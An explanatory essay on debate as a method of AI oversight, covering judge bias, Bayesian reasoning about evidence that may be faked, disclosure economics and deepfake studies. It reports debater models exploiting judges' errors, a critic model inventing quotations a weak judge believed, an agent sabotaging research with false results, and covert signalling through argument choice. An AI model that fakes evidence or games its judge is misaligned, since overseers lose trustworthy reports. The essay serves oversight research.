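# When evidence can be faked: how judges fall back on prior beliefs, and what this means for AI debate as oversight

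## What does debate-based oversight ask of its judge?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The verdict can serve as the reward in training, so that the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that the winning way to argue would be to tell the truth.

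In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates of this kind about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. One question asked who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. The debaters, both large language models, agreed that she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. Debater A said that they went prospecting, found no radioactivity and ate lunch. Debater B said that Eddie spent the hike teaching her about isotopes, and quoted a passage in which Eddie does explain isotopes. A replied by quoting Teena's mother, who asks Eddie to "explain what a radioisotope is". Nobody had said the mother was on the hike, so the lesson must have happened somewhere else, and A said it happened over dinner. The human judge correctly chose A, with 85% confidence.

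The mother's line is strong evidence against B's answer if it is really in the story, but if A made it up, the judge has just rewarded A for a fake quotation. Khan and colleagues' judges mostly didn't have to worry about this, because software compared each quotation with the story and marked the ones that matched.

### Why human feedback runs out

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Irving and colleagues explain why it is needed by describing what a person can still do as tasks get harder. A person can show a system how to classify an image, and the system can copy them. Almost nobody can show a robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip, but anyone can say whether an attempt looks like one. On still harder tasks, a person can't demonstrate a good answer and can't judge the system's answer either,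 because its flaws can be too subtle for them to find.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, relies on people's ability to judge a model's outputs. People rate or rank the outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this procedure teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that people most want help from AI where expert judgement is scarce, but they need expert judgement to know whether the help is any good.

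In debate, a second system, as capable as the first, searches for flaws in the first system's answer. A judge who would never have found a mistake may still recognise it once the second system points it out. The criticism might also be wrong, so the first system can respond, and the exchange continues until it reaches a question the judge can decide.

### The protocol

The original version has five steps:

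1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each commits to an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each towards whatever raises its chance of winning.

In this version the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, to test whether the correct answer wins when a capable opponent argues against it. Khan and colleagues gave each debater up to 150 words a round for three rounds. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for every extra round.

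*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of the last step, turning a verdict into a reward. The researchers trained a single Google model to play two parts. As "Alice" it solves a mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it criticises Alice's solution. A weaker model then judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The only other parts of the reward are penalties for bad formatting and excess length. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure what the model had learned, not to train the debaters. The debaters therefore have an incentive to learn and exploit the judge's systematic errors.

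The judge also influences answers outside the debates it sees. Irving and colleagues expected that paying people to judge every debate would be too expensive, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate. A bad habit in a few human judges could therefore affect many answers that were never debated.

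A short exchange can settle a large question because the one path that two strong opponents choose through the tree of possible arguments is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They leave out countless other considerations, such as beaches, cost and the time of year, but if Alice had a stronger line of attack she would have used it.

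"AI safety via debate" draws an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm H that outputs true or false. A single speaker can convince H of the answer to a question q when there is some statement x that H can check, written ∃x H(q, x), and questions of this form make up the class NP. With an opponent present, the speaker needs a statement that still convinces H after every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Under standard assumptions, this covers more questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

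Counting prime numbers is an example of this. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and eventually they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge has then checked a count that no person could carry out, using only some addition and one primality test. But the method depends on that final test, because the halving doesn't help a judge who has to take Alice's word for whether the last number is prime.

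### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The intuition is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent knows, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, they hope that the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that training can find this strategy. They present this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

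Debate requires debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger liar might tell lies that the other side cannot refute. Refutations also have to rest on evidence the judge can trust. When a question concerns a document or image too large to show the judge, the debaters reveal small pieces of it, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if those pieces cannot be lies. Their example is a coin that the debaters have seen and the judge never will. If one debater says heads and the other tails, lying is as easy as refuting the lie, and the judge can only guess.

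Debate also requires a judge who can set aside prior beliefs. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable instead of by its logic. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other may have no argument that would change the judge's mind.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that whether people are good enough judges is a question about human psychology that only experiments can answer, and that researchers could start at once by having people play both debaters and the judge. They suspected that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust would reach better conclusions than they could alone. But a judge with too much confirmation bias, the tendency to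 favour information that fits existing beliefs, might accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear what is wrong with it, and a debater's best strategy could then be quite malicious. Irving and Askell did not know which side of the threshold people are on, and they described the threshold as no more than an intuition.

Their own informal trials were not very reassuring. In one debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson who was present throughout believed the lying debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake, so never corrected it. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions during the debate.

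### Measuring the judge

Debate is usually evaluated by judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline for comparison. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one assigned answer, and the judge may question the expert before deciding. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which one knowledgeable system talks to one person who cannot verify what it says. Their human judges reached 84% accuracy in debates between people and 74% in consultancies with people. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

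Consultancy is a harsh comparison because the system is assigned the wrong answer half the time, and a real AI system would presumably be right more often than that. Some researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the system chooses which answer to defend. A judge can then do fairly well by deferring to a good system.

Accuracy also depends on the judge's prior, which is the probability the judge gives to an answer before seeing any evidence. Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories partly so that judges would have no useful opinion about the answers, and in 91% of their debates the judge's prior was between 45% and 55%. They note that they did not test debate on judges with strong existing views. Recchia and colleagues doubt that real evaluators will be so neutral. Someone checking a highly capable system may well assume from the start that it is right.

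Judges' high scores after a debate can be misleading, because some judges may have already known the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for their view before and after the debate, and set up the study so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Comparing the two answers shows how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled.

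### Checking, trusting and ignoring

A judge can check a debater's evidence against something the debater does not control, accept it on the debater's word, or ignore it and leave their opinion unchanged. Accuracy figures do not distinguish between these responses.

The judge in the Teena debate did some of each of the first two. Software could match the mother's words against the story, but the quotation does not mention dinner. The judge accepted that detail from Debater A. This was reasonable, because Debater B had also read the story and did not dispute the dinner, and even mentioned "a single dinner conversation" in its last statement. Michael and colleagues suspect that this happens often. A claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody supports it with a quotation, and this may be why their debaters used fewer quotations per round than their consultants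 did.

An accurate quotation can still mislead a judge. In another debate from Khan and colleagues, the question was what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul is looking for a source of protein and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's line but attributed it to Paul. The honest debater correctly objected, but kept repeating a quotation that did not show who was speaking. The judge noticed that neither side had verified evidence about the speaker, yet leaned towards the dishonest debater, at 55% confidence, because the highlighting showed that the words were in the text, even though it did not show who said them.

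When the evidence runs out, the judge has to rely on a sense of what is likely. In one of Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the judge had to decide why nobody in a town knows a man called Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name, and left out the passages that would have revealed the truth. The judge asked sensible questions but learned nothing useful from the answers. The judge wrote that there did not seem to be evidence for an interstellar visitor, that the townspeople would probably have noticed an alien, and that the false name was slightly more likely. Reasoning that would be excellent in ordinary life led the judge to the wrong answer about this story.

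It is sensible to ignore worthless evidence and to trust a speaker whom a well-informed rival is watching. But when the verdict also determines the debaters' reward, either habit can cause problems if taken too far. A judge who trusts too easily rewards debaters for inventing things. A judge who ignores all evidence gives them the same reward whether they argue well or badly, and if they can choose their answers, they do best by choosing whatever the judge already believed. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

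### Where debate stands

For several years debate was mostly a theoretical proposal with a few small experiments, but it has since moved closer to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might one day rely on it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the company, for instance by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that continued training keeps the error rate from drifting after deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

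The judge matters most for the claim that good play means correct answers. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out over training, but systematic mistakes do not, and they name claims that play on human biases or emotions as a possible source. They limit their sketch to questions about AI research partly because they expect people to be less biased there, yet they still think good human input will be among the hardest parts to secure. They suggest better tools for judges and rules that let debaters block types of claim that people tend to judge wrongly. They do not believe anyone can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, where one of the alignment team's research agendas starts from the gaps in the sketch. The Australian AI Safety Institute also collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

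Kenton and colleagues also used debate to train a model, which became less prone to exploit its judge than it did when trained with a single speaker. But when they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them, even though it had Alice's whole solution and could in principle have checked.

A judge who has not read the story cannot check quotations against it. Suppose the Teena debate had come without the software that marks matching quotations. Debater A could still quote the mother's line, but Debater B could just as easily invent one in which Eddie explains isotopes halfway up a hill, and each could accuse the other of forgery. A judge who knows this has good reason to give both quotations less weight, since a false answer could have evidence that looks as good as the evidence for a true one. The verdict might then depend on the quality of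 the cross-examination, with an informed opponent exposing the invention. Or it might depend on what the judge believed before the debate began, in which case training would reward debaters for agreeing with the judge. Voters and newspaper readers already face a version of this problem with deepfakes, the convincing false recordings that AI can generate.

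## What should a rational judge do with evidence that may be fake?

A judge who cannot check a quotation can still reason about it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for learning from evidence, works for evidence that somebody may have invented as well as for evidence that is certainly real. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The rule is:

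posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the judge's odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the judge's opinion unchanged.

Suppose 80% of stories contain a passage that supports the right answer, and 10% contain a passage that seems to support a given wrong answer, as the narrator's line did in the debate about Tangier. If software has confirmed that a quoted passage is real, the judge should multiply the odds of the answer it supports by 0.8/0.1, or 8. A judge who gave that answer a probability of 0.3 should now give it 0.77.

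### Adding fabrication

Without the software, the judge has to consider that the debater may have found no such passage and made one up. Let *a* be the probability that genuine evidence exists if the claim is true, and *b* the probability that it exists if the claim is false. A debater who has genuine evidence presents it, and one who has none fakes it with probability *f*. The judge cannot tell fake evidence from genuine evidence.

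If the claim is true, the judge sees evidence with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*, because the debater either has it or lacks it and fakes it. If the claim is false, the probability is *b* + (1 − *b*)*f*. So:

likelihood ratio = (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*) / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *f* is 0, the ratio is *a*/*b*. When *f* is 1, the judge always sees evidence, whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. The table gives the results for *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, for one judge who initially doubts the claim and another who initially believes it.

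| Fabrication rate *f* | Likelihood ratio | Judge with prior 0.3 ends at | Judge with prior 0.7 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 4.32 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The judges start 0.40 apart. If nobody fakes, the evidence brings them within 0.18 of each other, and both now think the claim is probably true. Once *f* passes about 0.3, the doubter's verdict no longer depends on the evidence, because the evidence can't raise this judge's belief above 0.5. At *f* = 0.9, the judges end almost exactly as far apart as they began. Neither is biased, since both applied the same rule correctly, but an observer who saw them keep opposite opinions after looking at the same evidence might suspect prejudice.

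The first few fakes weaken the evidence most. Raising *f* from 0 to 0.1 nearly halves the likelihood ratio, because 90% of debaters on the false side have no genuine evidence and so might fake it, compared with 20% on the true side. The ratio also can never exceed 1/*f*, because the top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least *f*. If one in ten debaters without evidence would fake it, no single item can multiply the odds by more than 10, however strong it would be if fakes were impossible. For example, evidence that turns up for 80% of true claims and only 1% of false ones has a ratio of 80 without fakes, but about 7.5 at *f* = 0.1.

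A judge can still learn as much as ever when a debater presents no evidence. This happens with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) if the claim is true and (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) if it is false. The factor (1 − *f*) cancels out of the ratio, which stays at 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. When faking is common, though, debaters hardly ever present nothing.

The formula uses the same *f* for debaters on both sides, which fits debaters who are rewarded only for winning. If only debaters defending false claims faked evidence, the ratio at *f* = 0.9 would be 0.8/0.91, or 0.88, and the judge should trust the claim slightly less after seeing the evidence.

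### When both sides can produce evidence

In a debate, the opponent may have evidence too. Suppose genuine evidence for each answer exists with probability 0.8 if that answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, independently of what the other side has. If only Debater A presents evidence, the judge learns from both A's evidence and B's silence, and the combined ratio without fabrication is 36. If both present evidence, the two ratios cancel exactly at any value of *f*, leaving the judge with the prior.

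Fabrication makes the stand-off, where both sides have something to show, common. It occurs in 8% of debates when nobody fakes, about 50% at *f* = 0.5 and 89% at *f* = 0.9. A judge who has no initial leaning and guesses when the two sides look equal would be right in 85% of debates without fakes, 68% at *f* = 0.5 and 54% at *f* = 0.9. At *f* = 0.9, a judge who does have a leaning would decide nearly nine in ten debates by that leaning alone.

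These calculations leave out cross-examination, in which either side can accuse the other of forgery. Whether such accusations are informative depends on what a debater risks by making a false one.

### Withholding, lying and the cost of lying

Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1980s. In their basic model, a sender knows something and a receiver must act on it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) places the two classic versions at opposite ends of a range.

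At one end, the sender can hide evidence but cannot forge it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that such senders will tend to disclose everything. Suppose sellers of used cars each have a mechanic's score from 1 to 10, which they can show or hide but not alter. If they all hid their scores, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or better would gain by showing theirs. Buyers would then assume that a hidden score was between 1 and 5, averaging 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. This continues until only sellers with the lowest score hide it, and buyers can then infer what the hidden score is. Economists call this process unravelling.

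Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has a score. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) cites a 1985 result by Ronald Dye that silence becomes ambiguous when evidence is sometimes unavailable or hard to verify, so some senders can conceal what they know by staying silent. Setting *a* at 0.8 creates the same ambiguity, since one in five debaters with a true claim has no evidence to show.

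Cheap talk is at the other extreme, where the sender can lie without direct penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's can still convey some information, but only by saying which of several ranges the truth lies in. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version in which the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount.

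If that amount is 0.1, the sender can credibly convey only whether the truth is above or below 0.3. The receiver estimates 0.15 on hearing "below" and 0.65 on hearing "above". A sender who knows the truth is 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so senders prefer to say "below" when the truth is lower than 0.3 and "above" when it is higher. A finer scale would tempt them to exaggerate. If the sender wants the estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, the receiver can learn nothing from the sender's message.

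A consultant assigned to defend one answer is in a worse position than any of these senders, because the consultant wants the judge to accept that answer whether or not it is true. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which cheap talk conveys no information in any equilibrium (a situation in which neither party could do better by changing strategy alone). In theory, the judge should ignore anything the consultant says but cannot back up.

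Adding a second debater who wants the opposite verdict doesn't solve the problem if debaters can say anything without penalty and the judge can't check it. Whatever rule the judge uses to turn statements into verdicts, the debaters are playing a zero-sum game whose payoffs depend only on what they say, not on what is true. When both play optimally, Debater A has the same chance of winning whether A is right or wrong, so the verdict carries no information about the answer. Irving and colleagues' hidden coin is the simplest example.

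Wolitzky describes one way a receiver can still get the truth from two senders: believe them when they agree, and do something that hurts them both when they disagree. A debate judge cannot use this threat, because any verdict that hurts one debater helps the other.

Kartik's own model covers the cases in between, where senders can lie but something deters them. They may face random audits with penalties, have to work to falsify a record, or dislike lying. In Kartik's equilibria nearly everybody exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and is not fooled on average. Senders still have to exaggerate, because the receiver would discount an honest claim too. For example, stock analysts whose employers have business ties to a company tend to inflate their recommendations of its shares, and if one of them gave an honest rating, readers would assume something worse. As the deterrents grow stronger,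 communication approaches complete honesty, and as they weaken towards nothing, more and more senders make the same, most flattering claims.

The crowding happens because there is a limit to how flattering a claim can be. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) studied a version without that limit. In it, even a tiny disincentive to lie let the receiver work out the truth, because senders with better news could always claim a little more. A debate looks more like the version with a limit, because once a debater has fabricated a quotation that settles the question, an honest opponent with a real one cannot produce anything better.

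The same trap appears in the fabrication formula if faking carries a penalty. Suppose a single consultant's reward is the judge's final probability, which starts at 0.5. When nobody fakes, evidence raises that probability to 0.89 and silence lowers it to 0.18, so faking adds 0.71 to the reward of a consultant who has no real evidence. When almost everyone fakes, evidence leaves the probability at about 0.5, but silence still lowers it to 0.18, so faking still adds 0.32.

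If the burden of faking evidence, in effort or expected punishment, is below 0.32, every consultant without evidence will fake it, despite the judge's scepticism. If the burden is above 0.71, none will. At 0.5, about a third will. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 would therefore raise *f* from 0 to 1.

Real AI systems don't play these games perfectly. Mahmud and colleagues built a game called MixTalk in which one language model, the sender, writes a message mixing checkable and uncheckable claims, and another, the receiver, has a limited budget for checking. They ran tournaments among five models in settings based on recruitment, insurance claims and used-car listings. Senders incurred a penalty when a perfectly reliable check contradicted an explicit claim. Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers. Senders also switched between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the possibilities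 for checking changed.

In one insurance case, the sender reported a laboratory test and played up the diagnosis, but left out the patient's risk factors. The receiver checked some of what it had been told and noticed the omission. It then connected the missing information with severe complaints and assessed the claim too favourably. The receiver was right to treat the omission as informative, but it drew the wrong conclusion.

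### Which assumptions a debate meets

Early formal work on debate assumed that the judge could check the debaters' claims. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) described the world as a long list of features. Debaters take turns revealing features, and the judge updates by Bayes' rule from a correct prior. The model leaves out lies about features. Kovařík and Carey argue that lying is a losing move if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test it and penalise the liar.

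The judge in this model can test only one feature per debate, but that single test can deter lies about any feature, because the opponent knows which statement is false and directs the test to it. When this keeps the debaters honest about features, a debate of *N* rounds reaches the right answer to any question that depends on at most *N* features, since either debater can reveal them all without the other's help. Without the test, this guarantee is lost and the model becomes one of cheap talk between opponents.

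Khan and colleagues' debates about stories come close to the disclosure end of Kartik's range for quoted text, because software marked the quotations that matched the story. Debaters could leave passages out but could not pass off an invented one as verified, and an opponent who had read the same story could supply what was missing. Claims outside the quotation marks were unverified talk, at least formally, though a debater who lied there risked being contradicted by a verified quote.

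Limits on length weaken the case for full disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* adds a cost of communicating to a model with competing parties, and finds that in typical cases the parties never reveal everything. A limit of 150 words a round acts as such a cost, since every quotation takes space from another argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* identifies a separate problem. Several honest arguments may support the same correct verdict, and a debater can choose among them to pass on information about something else, a choice that checking each item for accuracy does not limit.

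Removing the software without replacing it moves the debaters much closer to the cheap-talk end. A language model can write a false quotation as easily as it can copy a real one, and perhaps more easily, because it doesn't have to find a suitable passage. Lying is then risky only because the opponent might expose the fake in a way the judge can recognise, for example by showing that it contradicts something both sides accept. An inconsistency that a careful reader can see is a check, even if a weak one.

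### Deepfakes and trust in recordings

Philosophers writing about deepfakes give a similar account of evidence. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. The measure comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) explain it in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*. A signal carries information about an event if the signal is more probable when the event happened than when it didn't, and the amount is given by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is the likelihood ratio again. Deepfakes make convincing footage of an event more probable when the event didn't happen, so all footage carries less information, including genuine footage.

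Atencia-Linares and Artiga compare this to mimicry in snakes. Some harmless milk snakes have the same coloured bands as venomous coral snakes. The more of these milk snakes there are, the less a predator can infer about venom from the bands, even though the coral snakes have not changed. In their numerical example, a video of a politician committing a crime once had a 0.9 probability of being true and now has a probability of 0.5.

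These numbers are probabilities after watching the video, so how much information the video gives depends on the viewer's prior. If a viewer's prior for the crime was 0.5, a result of 0.5 means that the video now gives no information. But a viewer with a prior of 0.05 needed a ratio of 171 to reach 0.9 and still needs a ratio of 19 to reach 0.5. For that viewer, the video is much weaker evidence than it was, but still stronger than anything in the table above.

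Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce information but doubt that the loss is serious. They argue that signals in nature stay reliable because sender and receiver share an interest, because some signals are physically hard to fake, because faking takes more effort than honesty, or because others punish cheats. They find all four in photography. People mostly want accurate pictures of their families and holiday flats, cameras work automatically, doctoring an image takes extra effort, and newspapers penalise photographers who do it.

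They add that it can be worth responding to a signal that is often false if mistakes do little harm. A bee loses little by visiting a flower without pollen, so it can keep visiting even when empty flowers outnumber full ones. If the empty flowers were carnivorous, a few would be enough to make it stop.

Part of this reply is out of date. In 2022 Atencia-Linares and Artiga could say that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing skill, a lot of time and many source recordings, but video generators that work from a typed description have since removed most of those requirements. The reply also applies poorly to debate, because opposing debaters share no interest in the verdict and inventing a quotation takes no special effort. The remaining options are punishment and signals that are hard to fake, such as a quotation that software has matched to its source.

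Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings serve as an "epistemic backstop" by keeping spoken testimony honest. Sometimes they correct it directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. More often, recordings work indirectly, because people describe an event more carefully when they know that somebody may have recorded it. When the FBI director James Comey described his conversations with Donald Trump, he had reason to think that tapes might exist, which Rini takes as a reason to believe him.

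If people can dismiss any recording as a fake, recordings no longer serve as a backstop, and liars gain even if no deepfake ever fools anyone. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this gain the liar's dividend. In the formula, easier fabrication raises *f* for recordings. It also raises *f* for testimony, because recordings had helped deter lying. Fallis's argument concerns the first effect, and Rini's main worry is the second.

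Rini also explains why asking for more evidence may stop working. In 2016 a reporter said that Trump's campaign manager had grabbed her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two videos showing it from different angles. Two recordings were far more convincing than one, because nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight. If faking is easy, someone willing to fake one recording can also fake the second, so the judge can't treat them as independent and multiply the ratios. The same is true of ten quotations from a debater who may be inventing them.

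Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues against Rini that trust in recordings has always rested on social practices, including how people make, edit and publish them and what happens to those who cheat. Rini treats watching a video as close to seeing the event, and thinks deepfakes would reduce video to the level of somebody's word. For Habgood-Coote, deepfakes are another violation of the rules, like misleading edits and clips shown out of context. They make video less reliable but don't change the kind of evidence it is.

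History supports this. In 1871, Eugène Appert staged the crimes of the Paris Commune with actors, pasted the heads of real Communards onto them, and sold the photomontages. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'". Newspaper photographs became more trustworthy over the following decades, even though they could still be altered. Press photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult.

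This is good evidence that *f* was never zero and that social rules can bring it down. It is less reassuring about the present, because a higher *f* can make evidence nearly useless without any new kind of evidence appearing. By the last row of the table, the judges have learned almost nothing. The rules that Habgood-Coote describes also depended on people having careers to lose. A debater in training has no reputation outside the debates, so its designers would have to build a penalty for faking into the reward, which requires someone to find out which quotations were fake.

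These calculations assume that the judge knows *f*, but real judges have to guess it. In the worked example, if the true rate of faking is 0.9, a judge with a prior of 0.3 should end at 0.32, but one who assumes that nobody fakes ends at 0.77. A judge who assumes a rate of 0.9 when nobody fakes makes the opposite mistake and ends at 0.32 instead of 0.77. Rini expects opinion about a disputed tape to split along party lines, as it would if people's estimates of *f* depended on whose side the tape hurt. A judge needs an estimate of how common fakes are before applying Bayes' rule, and most people get theirs from what they have heard about deepfakes.

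## Once fakes are possible, do people doubt real evidence, believe fakes, or both?

Someone who learns that fakes are common might look more carefully and get better at telling real items from fake ones, an ability called discernment. Or they might trust everything less. Both responses lead people to reject more fakes, so an experiment that shows participants only fakes cannot show which response occurred.

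Suppose a viewer watches 50 real videos and 50 fake ones, and labels 10 of the real ones and 20 of the fake ones as fake. The viewer then reads a warning about deepfakes and watches 100 more videos. The table shows two possible results.

| | Real videos called fake (of 50) | Fakes called fake (of 50) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| After, with more doubt | 30 | 40 | 60 |
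| After, with more discernment | 10 | 40 | 80 |

Either way, the viewer catches twice as many fakes as before. But the viewer who has only become more doubtful also rejects 20 more real videos, and is no better at telling real from fake. Researchers separate the two effects with two measures from signal detection theory. The first, d′, measures how differently a person responds to real and fake items, and is 0 for someone who cannot tell them apart. In the example, d′ stays at 0.59 when only doubt increases, but rises to 1.68 when discernment improves. The second, c, measures how far a person leans towards one answer regardless of the item.

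General doubt does the most harm when fakes are rare. If five of the 100 videos were fake, the extra doubt would cut the viewer's correct answers from 78 to 42, whereas if 95 were fake, it would raise them from 42 to 78. Estimates of how common fakes are vary widely. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, cite research suggesting that the vast majority of information in an average news diet is accurate. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, the deepfake expert Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. These estimates cover different material, since much of what people watch online isn't news.

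### Warnings and real videos

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested how a warning about deepfakes affects trust in real and fake footage. They hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They showed 1,396 Americans either the real recording or a deepfake of it, in which software had covered the actor's face with a computer-generated copy. Half saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Afterwards, everyone rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to 3.

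Without the warning, the deepfake scored −0.4, so people leaned towards thinking it was real. The warning raised its score by 0.5 and the real video's by 0.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the warning had helped people tell the two videos apart, the deepfake's score should have risen more. The test was hard because both videos had the same script and face, so only small visual flaws separated them.

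In a second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. They analysed answers from 1,925 people who knew his party. The warning raised the share who called the clip a deepfake from 24% to 35%. People who had seen the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to say yes when asked later whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

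This looks like a retreat to prior beliefs. The clip contradicted what most people expect of a Republican, and after the warning more of them trusted that expectation over the clip. But Ternovski and colleagues did not include a clip of Romney saying something typical of his party, so their experiment cannot show whether a warning reduces belief in surprising footage more than in unsurprising footage.

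The warning also appeared above the video, and some participants may have taken it as a hint about that clip. As Ternovski and colleagues point out, people usually hear about deepfakes from the news, perhaps long before they see a video they might doubt. The effect could fade in that time, or repeated news stories could strengthen it.

Suspecting fakes without being able to identify them can have serious consequences. Ternovski and colleagues describe a case in Pennsylvania in which police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off the squad. Forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

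Tulin and colleagues tested a longer and less direct warning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce political disinformation. The example was a fake report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a similar video about making art with the same tools, and a third watched nothing. All three groups then saw eight news items, four real and four AI-generated fakes, each with a headline and an image. For each item, they said whether the event had happened.

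People who had watched the disinformation video were more likely to call both real and fake items fake. Their odds of doing so were 1.16 times those of the group that watched nothing, which would raise the share of people calling an item fake from 50% to about 54%. The art video had a slightly smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Neither video made people better at telling real items from fakes, and people in every group could barely do so (average d′ across all participants was only 0.15).

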